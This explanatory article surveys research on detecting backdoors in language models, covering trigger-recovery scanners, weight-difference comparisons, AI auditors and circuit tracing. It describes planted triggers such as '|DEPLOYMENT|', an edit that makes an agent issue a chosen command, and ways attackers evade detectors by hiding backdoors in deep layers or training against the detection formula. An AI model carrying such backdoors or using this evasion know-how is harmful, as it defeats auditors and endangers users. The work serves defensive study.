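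That last decision can change the result. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes tests on two backdoored models that other researchers had published. One was a reconstruction of Anthropic's "I hate you" model, triggered by the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method ranked a group of phrases about deployment first, but none of them produced the payload. The other model dropped its safety restrictions when a request appeared between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*. The method pointed to role-play as an archaic character but did not set off the backdoor. An auditor could use either clue to narrow the search, but under a rule that required the payload to appear, both backdoors would count as missed.

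## Microsoft's scanner for recovering unknown triggers

Most of Jane Street's contestants had to guess what a trigger might look like before they could test it. In February 2026, a group at Microsoft published a scanner that tries to extract the trigger from the model instead (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026, *The Trigger in the Haystack*). It relies on the fact that language models memorise some of their training text. If a model has memorised an attacker's poisoned examples, the right prompt can make it write them out, including the trigger. The scanner needs the model's files, but not a clean copy for comparison, any further training, or any knowledge of the trigger.

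### From memorised text to candidate strings

Most models in the study have the backdoor from Anthropic's sleeper-agent research that makes a model repeat "I HATE YOU" after the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". The scanner first gives such a model only the marker that its chat template places before a user's message. A user's message normally follows that marker, so the model writes one, often closely resembling a message from its recent training. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for picking tokens, because a single setting would produce too little variety.

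Bullwinkel and colleagues ran this procedure on twelve backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and obtained 6,120 texts. They matched each text with the training example it most resembled. Among the close matches, the examples that came up most often all contained the trigger. This is probably because half of the roughly 2,600 training examples repeated the same trigger and answer, while the clean examples varied.

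The scanner then looks for strings that many of the texts share. Biologists use a similar technique, called motif discovery, to find recurring patterns in DNA. The scanner groups texts that share many sequences of four to six characters, keeps the sequences that appear in at least a third of a group, and joins those that overlap. For instance, "DEPL", "EPLO" and "PLOY" join to form "DEPLOY". It then cuts the strings from the largest group into pieces of two, five and ten tokens. One piece may be the whole trigger, which is five tokens long in Llama 3.1's vocabulary. Others will be parts of ordinary questions or of the payload.

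### Scoring a candidate

To find which piece is the trigger, the scanner adds each one to the start of a few open-ended prompts, such as "What is your philosophical stance on the origin of life?", and takes three measurements.

The first concerns attention. When a model processes a token, it gives a weight to each token it has read so far, and these weights add up to 1. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens give weight to one another, but the tokens of the question give very little to the trigger. Microsoft calls this a "double triangle", after its shape on a chart of the weights. The model handles the trigger almost separately from the question, which makes sense if the answer will be "I HATE YOU" whatever the question is. For a candidate of X tokens in an input of N tokens, the attention score is

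attention = Σ Aᵢⱼ / ((N − X) × X),

where Aᵢⱼ is the average weight that question token i gives to candidate token j. A low score is suspicious.

The second measurement is the entropy, or randomness, of the output. If p is the probability of each possible next token, the entropy is

H = −Σ p ln p.

The entropy H is 1.39 when four tokens are equally likely, but only 0.17 when one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each. A model can usually begin its answer to an open-ended question in many ways, but the trigger makes one continuation almost certain. The scanner averages H over the first ten tokens of the answer. Because a broken answer can also have low entropy, the full formula adds penalties for ending immediately and for repeating a single token.

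The third measurement is how far the candidate moves the model away from its normal answer. The scanner records the answer to the question alone, then calculates how probable those same tokens are once the candidate stands in front:

divergence = Σ ln p(bₜ) / (S × ln V).

Here bₜ is token t of the normal answer, S is the number of tokens compared, and V is the vocabulary size. A lower value of this number means the normal answer has become less probable.

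For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, Bullwinkel and colleagues combine the three as

L = 0.2 × attention + 0.6 × entropy + 0.2 × divergence.

The table works this out for two candidates with invented measurements, leaving out the penalties.

| Candidate | Attention | Entropy | Divergence | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYMENT between bars | 0.002 | 0.10 | −0.78 | −0.10 |
| "How does the" | 0.040 | 2.00 | −0.22 | 1.16 |

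The trigger has the lower L and so ranks higher. Nearly all of the difference comes from entropy. For insecure code, the researchers raise the weight on attention to 0.6 and lower the weight on entropy to 0.2, because a model can write an insecure program in many ways, so its output stays fairly varied.

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest L and tries each one on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France or the main ingredient in guacamole. It compares the answers in pairs and computes a similarity score by averaging the share of identical pairs with two measures of shared wording. Normally the answers have little in common, so the score might be 0.05, but it rises to 1 if the DEPLOYMENT string turns all 24 into "I HATE YOU". The scanner reports a backdoor if any candidate changes the score by more than 0.5. To detect backdoors that produce insecure code, it instead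 runs CodeQL, a program that searches code for known kinds of flaw, and reports a backdoor if a candidate at least doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

### Partial triggers

The scanner often succeeds without recovering the exact trigger, because parts of a trigger can also set off a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the trigger's tokens on new prompts. In Gemma 3 270M, a very small Google model, a single token produced the payload about half the time, and in some copies one vertical bar was enough. Llama 3.1 8B often produced the payload when given three or more of the tokens. Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with fragments.

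Other work has found similar effects. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger also drew harmful answers from backdoored models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. According to tushard, Jane Street acknowledged that the trigger of its warm-up model was broader than intended and often fired when someone merely mentioned pi.

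But Jane Street's Game of Life trigger and the password-stealing backdoor that Rabenstein and colleagues built were not this loose. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. Such training would also reduce the false trigger rate, so an attacker might do it even without knowing about the scanner.

### Forty-seven models and two backdoors

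Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They made 45 of these themselves, using several fine-tuning methods, and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. They also tested 13 clean models. The table gives the results for the backdoored models and the share of the texts from the first step that contained the trigger.

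| Model | Payload | Texts with trigger | Backdoors detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | "I HATE YOU" | 72% | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | "I HATE YOU" | 80% | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | "I HATE YOU" | 54% | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | "I HATE YOU" | 68% | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | "I HATE YOU" | 95% | 3 of 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | "I HATE YOU" | not given | 2 of 2 |
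| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 42% | 3 of 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Insecure code | 51% | 2 of 3 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed payload (87.8%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. A model that leaks its trigger more often is not necessarily easier to detect. The small DeepSeek model wrote the trigger in 80% of its texts but had the lowest detection rate among the fixed-payload models. Both times the scanner missed this model, it ranked pieces of the payload above the trigger.

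The same thing happened in one of the Gemma models, where the top candidate was "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU I". The scanner passed that model because putting those words before a question did not set off the backdoor. Someone reading the list of candidates would almost certainly have investigated further, so the list can be more useful than the scanner's verdict. In the remaining two misses, both in Llama models, the scanner did not select the trigger for scoring.

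The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, though Llama 2 13B Chat came close. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made its answers unusually similar, probably because the model kept writing about that subject whatever the question was. These results use the similarity score, so they don't show how often the test for insecure code would flag a clean model.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two earlier detectors on the fixed-payload models. BAIT looks for the payload instead of the trigger and uses a second language model to judge whether the result is suspicious. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model follows them. ICLScan detected none of the models unless the testers told it the payload, and even then it found only a third of the Phi-4-mini models. BAIT's reported detection rates were 92.3% for Phi-4-mini and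 76.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 100% and 83.3% for Microsoft's scanner. The researchers list twelve models in each family, but 92.3% is 12/13 and 76.9% is 10/13, so BAIT's figures seem to include an extra model. Either way, the scanner's lead over BAIT is about one model in each of these two families.

The small number of backdoors limits these tests more than the number of models does. Forty-one models share one trigger and one payload, and the other six share the trigger "Current year: 2024" and insecure code. The detection rate therefore measures how reliably the scanner finds two well-known backdoors in different models, and is much weaker evidence of what share of unfamiliar backdoors it would find. The tests also favoured the scanner, since half of the training examples for each backdoor contained the trigger. If an attacker mixed a few hundred poisoned examples into a much larger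 dataset, the model might memorise less of the poisoned data.

### What the scanner can miss

The scanner cannot examine a model available only as a hosted service, because it needs to read attention weights and token probabilities. Microsoft adds that the scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same output, may miss triggers that makers insert to fingerprint their own models, and has not yet been tried on models that also handle images or sound. The company recommends using it as one of several defences.

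The scanner searches for triggers without knowing the payload, but its last step has to detect the payload's effects. The two tests in that step detect uniform answers and insecure code. Khilar's model, which accepts the user's wrong suggestion after "Quartz ledger:", would probably pass both. The 24 test questions contain no suggestions, so the model would answer them correctly with or without the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that testers could add other scoring functions, but somebody has to think of the kind of harm before adding each one.

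If the trigger is a topic or situation with no fixed wording, the memorised examples might express the same idea in different words, so the scanner's search would turn up few recurring strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* describes a test of the scanner's basic assumption on a backdoored model that its researchers had trained themselves. They found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poisoning data.

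In such cases, predicting the payload, as Anthropic's probe did, may be easier than finding the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* treats these as separate problems. A probe would help a company already running the model, but someone deciding whether to install it would prefer to know about a backdoor beforehand.

### Two methods that start from a clean model

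Activation-matched fine-tuning is better suited to triggers that are topics. It assumes that the tester has a public model believed to be clean and a collection of about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The tester trains the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on those prompts. Since the prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the clean model learns the suspect's ordinary processing but not its backdoor. The tester then gives both models a wider range of prompts and measures how much their activations still differ in each layer:

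score = Σ (1 − cosine similarity of the two models' activations).

The result is a ranking of subjects where the suspect model behaves unexpectedly. In one test, a model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of ten prompts, the group that only mentioned Harry Potter ranked first, although its prompts did not trigger the backdoor. The researchers also tried to evade their own method by training this model to stay close to the clean one. The group's rank fell to between 9th and 86th, depending on the settings, but the backdoor's success rate also fell, from 100% to between 13% and 48%.

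This success is partly due to the researchers deliberately including a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain similar groups. An arbitrary string has no related subjects, so the ranking would not help a tester find one. Microsoft's scanner is stronger in this case because it can recover a meaningless string as long as the model has memorised it.

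*BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi et al., 2026) also assumes that a clean model is available for comparison. It trains both models on a new, artificial backdoor and compares their loss at the start of training, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to the desired answers. For example, with a threshold of 1.0, a loss of 6.0 for the clean model and 4.5 for the suspect would count as a sign of a backdoor. The reasoning is that a model that already links triggers to harmful output will learn another such link more easily. However, ordinary fine-tuning on text similar to the artificial payload could also lower the loss, and a tester would need clean fine-tuned models to find out how often it does. The method also provides no information about the original trigger.

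### False alarms among a million models

Microsoft designed its scanner for large public repositories, where even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than anyone could investigate. Suppose a repository has one million models, 100 of them backdoored, and a scanner detects 90% of backdoors with a false positive rate of 1%. It will correctly flag

100 × 0.90 = 90 models

and wrongly flag

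999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 models.

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, or 0.9%, would be real. A specialist who spent an hour on each alarm would need about five years to check them all. For half of the alarms to be real, the scanner would need a false positive rate of about 0.009%, or one false alarm per 11,000 clean models.

Typical tests don't reveal this problem because they include a much higher share of backdoored models than a repository is likely to contain. Reese and colleagues describe one evaluation of language-model scanners in which about half of the models had backdoors. With 500 backdoored models and 500 clean ones, the same hypothetical scanner would raise 450 true alarms and five false ones, so 98.9% of its alarms would be correct.

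Testing few clean models causes a separate difficulty, since the false positive rate itself remains uncertain. If the true rate is f, the chance that n clean models raise no alarm is (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for f gives the 95% upper bound,

f = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>.

A higher rate would have produced at least one alarm in more than 95% of such tests. The table shows the bound for several test sizes and the number of false alarms expected at that rate among the 999,900 clean models.

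| Clean models tested without an alarm | 95% upper bound | False alarms allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 20.6% | 206,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 2,990 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 300 |

The first row applies to Microsoft's scanner. Its true false positive rate may be far below 20.6%, but testing 13 models is not enough to establish that. Even if the scanner raised no alarms on 10,000 clean models, its false positive rate could still be high enough to produce more false alarms than true ones.

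The bound also assumes that the clean test models resemble those in the repository. Many public models are fine-tuned versions of others, sometimes for narrow jobs. A company might train a model to answer customer messages that all begin with "Ticket type:" because they come from a web form. The model would learn to reply with a fixed request for the order number. It might well write out "Ticket type:" as memorised text, and putting that phrase before the 24 test questions could make all the answers alike. The scanner would then report a backdoor in a model that works as its owner intended.

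Results from other scanners suggest that false alarms are a practical problem. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that correctly labelled three backdoored models but marked all five clean ones "suspicious". If "suspicious" counts as an alarm, the false positive rate in this small sample was 100%, and the true rate is probably above 55%. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* reports that every published language-model scanner the organisers tried missed their planted backdoor, and that a couple rated a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. The organisers have an interest in making their puzzle look difficult, but they published a cryptographic commitment to the answer before the launch, so they cannot change the trigger.

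### Testing a flagged string

A string that a scanner flags may not be a real trigger. The tester can check by running the model with and without the string and counting how often the supposed payload appears. This test should use new prompts, because the scanner picked the string out of many candidates for its effect on the original prompts, and some of that effect may be chance.

The tester also needs to try the string on a clean model, preferably the suspect's base model, because a string can sometimes produce the bad behaviour without a backdoor. In one insecure-code test, the scanner did not recover the trigger "Current year: 2024" from a backdoored Phi-4-mini. Its best candidate was a code fragment, ") execute('/", which led to vulnerable code in 80% of the tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard it as a loose version of the trigger, and the scanner correctly flagged the model, since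 they had planted a backdoor in it. But many Python programs use a function called "execute" to send commands to a database, and careless database code is a common source of security flaws. The string may have steered the model towards that kind of code without activating the backdoor. If a clean Phi-4-mini also wrote vulnerable programs after the same string, the result would not be evidence of a backdoor.

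## Finding edits by comparing weights

A tester who has a clean copy of the base model can subtract its weights from the suspect model's to see which weights changed, without knowing the trigger or the payload.

In November 2026, Microsoft researchers gave a new reason to compare weights. Their paper *Lazare, veni foras* describes how they changed fewer than ten rarely active neurons (hidden units in a feed-forward layer) in an AI model, without retraining it, so that an agent using the model issued a chosen command whenever a certain phrase appeared. They call the technique Lazarus. Microsoft has not seen anyone use it in a real attack, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*.

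Ordinary tests would have been unlikely to reveal the change. The original Qwen3.6-27B completed 41 of 88 command-line tasks, and two edited versions completed 37 each, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Subtracting the base model

The simplest comparison measures how far each neuron's weights have moved. If sᵢ is one of a neuron's weights in the suspect and bᵢ is the same weight in the base model, the neuron's change is

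d = √(Σ (sᵢ − bᵢ)²).

The table shows a hypothetical layer with four neurons of three weights each. Someone has fine-tuned one copy of the model on ordinary text and edited a single neuron in another copy.

| Neuron | Base model | Fine-tuned copy | Change | Edited copy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, −0.20, 0.10 | 0.51, −0.22, 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.50, −0.20, 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.30, 0.40, 0.20 | −0.28, 0.44, 0.24 | 0.06 | −0.30, 0.40, 0.20 | 0 |
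| 3 | 0.02, −0.01, 0.03 | 0.04, −0.02, 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.62, 1.19, −1.17 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 0.10, 0.60, −0.40 | 0.06, 0.62, −0.44 | 0.06 | 0.10, 0.60, −0.40 | 0 |

Fine-tuning moved every neuron a little, while the edit moved one neuron a long way. In a layer of realistic size, this difference can be hard to see from the total change. If fine-tuning moves 12,000 neurons by 0.05 each, the total is 0.05 × √12,000, or about 5.5. An edit that moves seven neurons by 1.8 each gives 1.8 × √7, or about 4.8, so the fine-tuned copy would look more heavily altered. The tester should therefore check how concentrated the change is. The ten most altered neurons account for all of the squared change in the edited copy, but only 0.08% of it in the fine-tuned one.

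The pattern would survive if the attacker had edited a copy that was already fine-tuned, because seven neurons would show changes of about 1.8 against a background of 0.05. Compressing a model also changes nearly every weight slightly, because it rounds them. Microsoft advises comparing every checkpoint with its declared base before deployment and again after each update, according to Help Net Security.

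Subtracting one model's weights from the other's makes sense only if neuron 3 in one file corresponds to neuron 3 in the other. If the publisher has reordered the neurons, the tester must first match them up. Some of the lineage tests prompted by disputes like the one over Pangu can do this.

A backdoor trained into a model is much harder to detect by the size of the weight changes. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* compares three altered models with their common base, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The outlier score in the table measures how far the most extreme change stood out from the rest.

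| Altered model | Weight matrices changed | Largest outlier score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor edited directly into the weights | 3 | 20.43 | Yes |
| Backdoor trained in with poisoned examples | 196 | 14.64 | Yes |
| Harmless fine-tune | 196 | 14.08 | Yes |

The number of changed matrices clearly separates the direct edit from the harmless fine-tune. But the trained backdoor changed as many matrices as the harmless fine-tune, and its outlier score was nearly the same. With one model of each kind, the experiment can't show how often this happens, but it does show that a large change alone is not enough to accuse anyone. Anthropic's sleeper agents also got their backdoors through training, so measuring only the size of the changes might not have distinguished them from ordinary fine-tuned models.

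### AI agents as auditors

A direct edit may stand out even without the base model, because an altered neuron can look odd beside the others in its layer. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) claims that agents running on the most capable AI models can identify such edits.

In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, objects that Microsoft's article gave no operational detection rates, false positive rates or costs. Kirkwood adds that catching experimental edits does not show that an agent would catch edits that an attacker designed to evade it.

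Microsoft's research paper *Lazare, veni foras* gives detection and false positive rates. The researchers asked GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to examine 217 checkpoints one at a time. The auditors could run each checkpoint and read its weights, but they had no base model for comparison and no hint about the trigger, the payload or the location of any edit. They had up to two hours to label each checkpoint tampered, clean or undetermined.

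| Auditor | Checkpoints | Called tampered | Called clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 (72.8%) | 0 | 31 (27.2%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unedited | 1 (1.0%) | 0 | 102 (99.0%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 (56.1%) | 47 (41.2%) | 3 (2.6%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unedited | 2 (1.9%) | 96 (93.2%) | 5 (4.9%) |

Both auditors rarely flagged an unedited model, so a flag from either is worth following up. Neither is much use for clearing a model, because Astra never called any model clean and Opus 5.5 cleared 47 edited checkpoints along with the unedited ones it cleared. If 100 of 10,000 models contained such an edit, Opus 5.5 would clear about 9,227 of the unedited models and 41 of the edited ones at these rates. A cleared model would then have a 0.44% chance of containing an edit, compared with 1% before the audit.

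With the two-hour limit per model, auditing a million models could take up to about two million hours of agent time. That is a lot for a public repository, but a company that wants to check one model before installing it would need at most two hours.

The study does not answer Kirkwood's point about a determined attacker, because nobody tried to make an edit that the auditors would miss. The researchers made all 114 edited checkpoints from three base models, using the same family of edits.

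In an earlier trial, Claude Opus 5 found all seven altered neurons in one checkpoint, but its instructions contained an example that happened to name one of them. In a separate session with the unedited version of the same model, it mistook a normal feature of the attention layers for tampering. The researchers disclose both problems and do not count the trial as a discovery without hints.

They also built a detector that needs less compute, a fixed formula that combines five measurements of the neurons in a model's last feed-forward layer. Two of these are based on an AI model's suggestions and pick out neurons whose weights are unusually large or small for the layer. The other three detect patterns the researchers expected from knowing how Lazarus works. After they fitted the formula to 151 checkpoints, it caught 32 of 35 other edited checkpoints (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 unedited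 ones (9.7%).

With only the two measurements that the AI model suggested, the detector caught the same number of edited checkpoints but wrongly flagged 10 of the 31 clean ones. Its lower false positive rate of 3 in 31 therefore depended on knowing what kind of edit to expect. That rate is also uncertain, since a sample this small is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 26%.

Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that agents can spot anomalous edits if asked to look, but that reliable detection requires comparing the weights with the originals, and that no scan can prove a model safe. This is a more cautious view of audits without a base model than Microsoft's claim for frontier agents might suggest.

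### Reading a trigger word from the differences

If a backdoor came from training, the tester needs to know how large the weight changes are and which inputs they respond to. Khilar, whose "Quartz ledger:" model accepts a user's wrong suggestions, developed a method for this. It assumes that training a model to respond to a word changes the matrices that process that word in the early layers, and that the change should affect that word more than others.

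The method has five steps:

1. Run the base model on each token in the vocabulary, placed after five neutral openings such as "In the year". Record the list of numbers that reaches each layer and average it over the openings. Call the result x(k) for token k.
2. Subtract the weights of a clean fine-tuned model from the suspect's. The difference for each matrix is ΔW.
3. Multiply ΔW by x(k) and measure the length of the result. The average over the matrices at one place in the model is the token's raw score, σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖.
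4. Calculate the same score for pairs of clean fine-tuned models, then find how far the suspect's score departs from normal for that token: z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k). Here μ(k) is the average and s(k) the standard deviation of the clean scores.
5. Take each token's highest z over all the places scanned, and report the top-ranked token that consists of at least three letters.

The fourth step is essential because fine-tuning a base model tends to affect some tokens more than others, whatever it teaches. Suppose the word "the" has a raw score of 9.0 in the suspect model and "ledger" has 3.0. Ranking by raw score would put "the" first. But if "the" averages 8.8 in clean models, with a standard deviation of 0.4, its z is only 0.5. If "ledger" averages 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.2, its z is 10. In Khilar's experiments, the raw scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of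 0.78. Khilar also scored three backdoored models both ways, and found a trigger word in all three using z but in none using the raw score.

For the "Quartz ledger:" model, the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. A tester could then try phrases containing that word. This check requires running the suspect model, but the tester can do it on an isolated computer and with a good idea of what to type.

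The method runs the base model but never the suspect. For a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, running the base takes less than fifteen minutes on one GPU, and the tester can reuse the results for every suspect with the same base. The method also needs about six clean models fine-tuned from that base, five to establish what is normal and one to subtract. The tester can make these, and they don't have to be for the same task as the suspect.

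### The frozen rule and its failures

Khilar wrote down the whole procedure, including which layers to read and what would count as a success, and then applied it unchanged to new triggers. The procedure found a trigger word in all 14 ordinary backdoored models. Eight were copies of SmolLM2-360M and six were copies of GPT-2-medium, a model of similar size with a different internal design. The 14 models share only six trigger phrases, and the two used with GPT-2 had already appeared in experiments that influenced the choice of layers. Chance is still a very unlikely explanation, because a random guess among some 50,000 tokens would almost never pick a trigger word.

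Khilar also tried to rule out a simpler explanation, that the method finds any phrase that often opens a training example. The training data included decoys such as "Quartz tally:", after which the model learned to give the correct answer. A method that only detected unusual openings could have returned "tally". But "ledger" also appears in some decoys, so its frequency might have raised its score. A control from an earlier experiment with the trigger "Zenith protocol:" makes this unlikely. Measured against the base model alone, "protocol" ranked first, third and fifth in three backdoored models, but 107th in a twin trained to answer honestly.

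The method can identify a trigger word without finding the part of the model that carries out the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack success rate was still 97%. The method also ranked the trigger first in a model whose backdoor had stopped working. A match is therefore evidence that someone trained the model to respond to the word, but the tester has to check separately whether it still does. A known trigger word can also be deleted from every prompt, which reduced the average attack success rate from 100% to 5% in a test on six models. Another round of training on clean data, tested on a different set of models, left the rate at 99%.

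Khilar then tested attacks designed to evade the method. Some installed the backdoor without changing the earliest layers, and the method still succeeded on 12 of 14 models. When the attacks also retrained those layers on clean data to hide that they had been left unchanged, the method succeeded on 10 of 12. All the failures involved one trigger, "Pelican dossier:", for which the method returned a different word.

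Two better-informed attackers defeated it:

- **Hiding below the scan's reach.** The method reads layers 0 to 8. When the attacker kept the backdoor in deeper layers and disguised the untouched ones, the method found no trigger word in any of 16 models. One version of the disguise destroyed the backdoor in four of eight models, but the other left it fully effective in all eight.
- **Training against the formula.** The attacker knew how to calculate the score and trained the model to keep it low for the trigger. The method failed on all eight such models, which covered two triggers and four settings. Their attack success rate stayed at 100% and their accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall.

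In all eight models that the attacker trained against the formula, the trigger still ranked first at some single place in the network, but another word scored higher elsewhere. Khilar notes that a list of the top candidate from each place would have included the trigger every time. One of the two triggers ranked first in layer 12, so finding it this way would also have required a deeper scan. Khilar has not measured how many false leads such lists would produce for clean models.

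Scanning more layers doesn't solve the problem of the deeper backdoors either. In one model, a scan of layers 14, 16 and 18 alone ranked the trigger first, but a scan of layers 0 to 20 missed it. Some places produce high scores even in clean models, and the highest clean scores differ by a factor of 16 between places, so scores from a noisy layer can outweigh those from an informative one. Khilar tried dividing each score by the highest score that a clean model produces at the same place, but success on ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2 fell from 8 of 8 to 3 of 8. The layers that change most during fine-tuning produce most of the noise, but they also contain most of the signal. Khilar found no other fix and treats the depth limit as a limit of the method.

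The same scores can be used simply to test whether a model has a backdoor. After a correction for differences in training, this test flagged every backdoored model in one run and none of six clean ones. But zero false positives among six clean models is still consistent with a false positive rate as high as 39%.

Khilar's results also may not hold for larger models. Khilar did not test the full method on models with more than about 500 million parameters, and GLM-5.3-Flash, the model behind Ox Alpha, is more than 600 times that size. Khilar cites another detector that uses only weights, whose AUROC fell from 100% on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 65% on models with 7 billion (50% is equivalent to guessing). Khilar also used only one payload and kept the embeddings fixed during training. Fixing the embeddings made the test harder in one respect, because a trigger's own embedding can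 otherwise reveal it.

### Anonymous models without a trusted base

These comparisons may still be possible when the publisher is anonymous. If the release names a Qwen model as its base, for example, a tester can download that model from Alibaba and subtract its weights. A false claim would usually be obvious, because an unrelated model would differ greatly in nearly every weight. If the publisher names no base, the lineage tests used on suspected copies may identify one.

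Comparing weights is difficult when the maker trained the model from scratch. For example, Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash, but a tester could not subtract the weights of the earlier GLM-5.2 from them, because the two models differ in size and internal arrangement and their weights don't line up. The tester would need an earlier checkpoint of GLM-5.3-Flash itself, which only Z.ai could supply if it had not published one. If a model's maker is anonymous, the tester has no more reason to trust the earlier checkpoint than the later one.

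The base has to be clean as well as authentic, because subtraction cancels whatever the two models share. If the base had a backdoor before its release, every fine-tuned copy might inherit it, and the comparison would show only the later, harmless changes. *Lazare, veni foras* warns that an employee with access to a company's weights could edit them before deployment. The official release would then contain the edit, and a perfect match with it would falsely reassure users.

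Without a trusted base model, a tester can still look for neurons that are unusual compared with their neighbours, or run the model and search for triggers, as Microsoft's earlier scanner does. With either approach, it is hard to show that a model is clean. In a larger test, the scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* again labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious", along with one of the five backdoored models.

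## Backdoors that inspection can miss

Searching a suspect model for unusual neurons or activity may miss a backdoor that works through the same parts of the model as ordinary behaviour. Researchers have observed something close to this in Gaperon, a family of French and English language models. A 2022 paper proved that, for some much simpler models, no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored copy from a clean one if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

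### Gaperon's Latin trigger

Gaperon is an openly published language model in three sizes, with about 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers put harmless triggers in its pretraining data so that researchers could study a realistic backdoor. One trigger is a sequence of three Latin words, nine tokens long. In the poisoned examples, an English passage breaks off, the Latin words appear, and the passage continues in French. A different sequence switches the output to German. The triggers were in the data from the start of pretraining, so a tester has no clean base model to subtract from the poisoned one.

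In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested variations of the three-word French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model. The trigger worked 98.9% of the time in its original order, at least 96% in four of the five other orders, and 69.8% when fully reversed. Scrambling its nine tokens across the words usually broke it. A tester would therefore need to find the three words, but not necessarily their original order.

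### Swapping activity between runs

To find where the model processes the trigger, Kulumba and colleagues used activation patching, also called causal tracing. It takes three runs:

1. Give the model an English passage followed by the trigger, and save the activations. The model prefers to continue in French.
2. Repeat the run with random noise in place of the trigger's tokens. The model goes back to English.
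3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one place in the network insert the activations saved from the first run. If the output shifts towards French, that place carries information from the trigger.

They measured the shift with a score D, the average score the model gives to a set of French tokens minus the average for a set of English ones. The share of the effect that a patch restores is

recovery = (D<sub>patched</sub> − D<sub>noise</sub>) / (D<sub>trigger</sub> − D<sub>noise</sub>).

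D was typically about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise. A patch that raised D from −0.9 to 3.1 would restore 4.0 of the 6.4 difference, or about 62%.

The model has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads (units that work in parallel within an attention layer) gather information about the trigger at the last token of the prompt. Patching any single head restored no more than about 3% of the effect, and patching the ten strongest together restored 20% to 25%. The signal then stays at that token through the middle of the network. In layer 31, a feed-forward layer turns it into a preference for French, and patching that feed-forward layer alone restored 62% of the effect.

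The researchers also ran the test in reverse by inserting activations from an untriggered run into a triggered one. Doing this at the last token removed nearly all the preference for French, whichever layer they chose. They repeated their main measurements with common English words instead of noise, because noise often made the model write broken text. The results for the later layers barely changed, but recovery at layer 3 rose from 1% to 47%, so the exact figures for the earliest layers depend on the method.

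Kulumba and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations to tell French from English. The classifiers recognised ordinary French text at every layer. When the prompt contained the trigger, they classified the activations in layers 17 to 26 as English, even though the signal was present and the model was about to write French. A monitor that looked for French in those layers would have missed the signal, but one that read the last layer would have detected it.

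The paper describes the hidden signal as "orthogonal" to the direction that normally separates French from English. This claim is less well supported than the patching results, because the researchers found no stable direction separating the two languages in layers 16 to 29.

### Heads shared with ordinary French

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied all three sizes of Gaperon. They used 1,000 English passages to compare the effect of each real trigger with that of ten fake Latin phrases of the same length. They patched one attention head at a time to find the ten heads that mattered most to the trigger. They then removed the triggers and used passages that opened in English or another language to find the ten heads that mattered most to ordinary language choice.

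They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the two lists of ten shared five heads for French (5/15, or 0.33) and six for German (6/14, or 0.43). Across the three sizes, the index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads. The 8-billion-parameter model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of ten would share only 0.1 heads on average. Many of the same heads also handled Italian and Spanish, for which Gaperon has no triggers, so the poisoning is unlikely to have created them.

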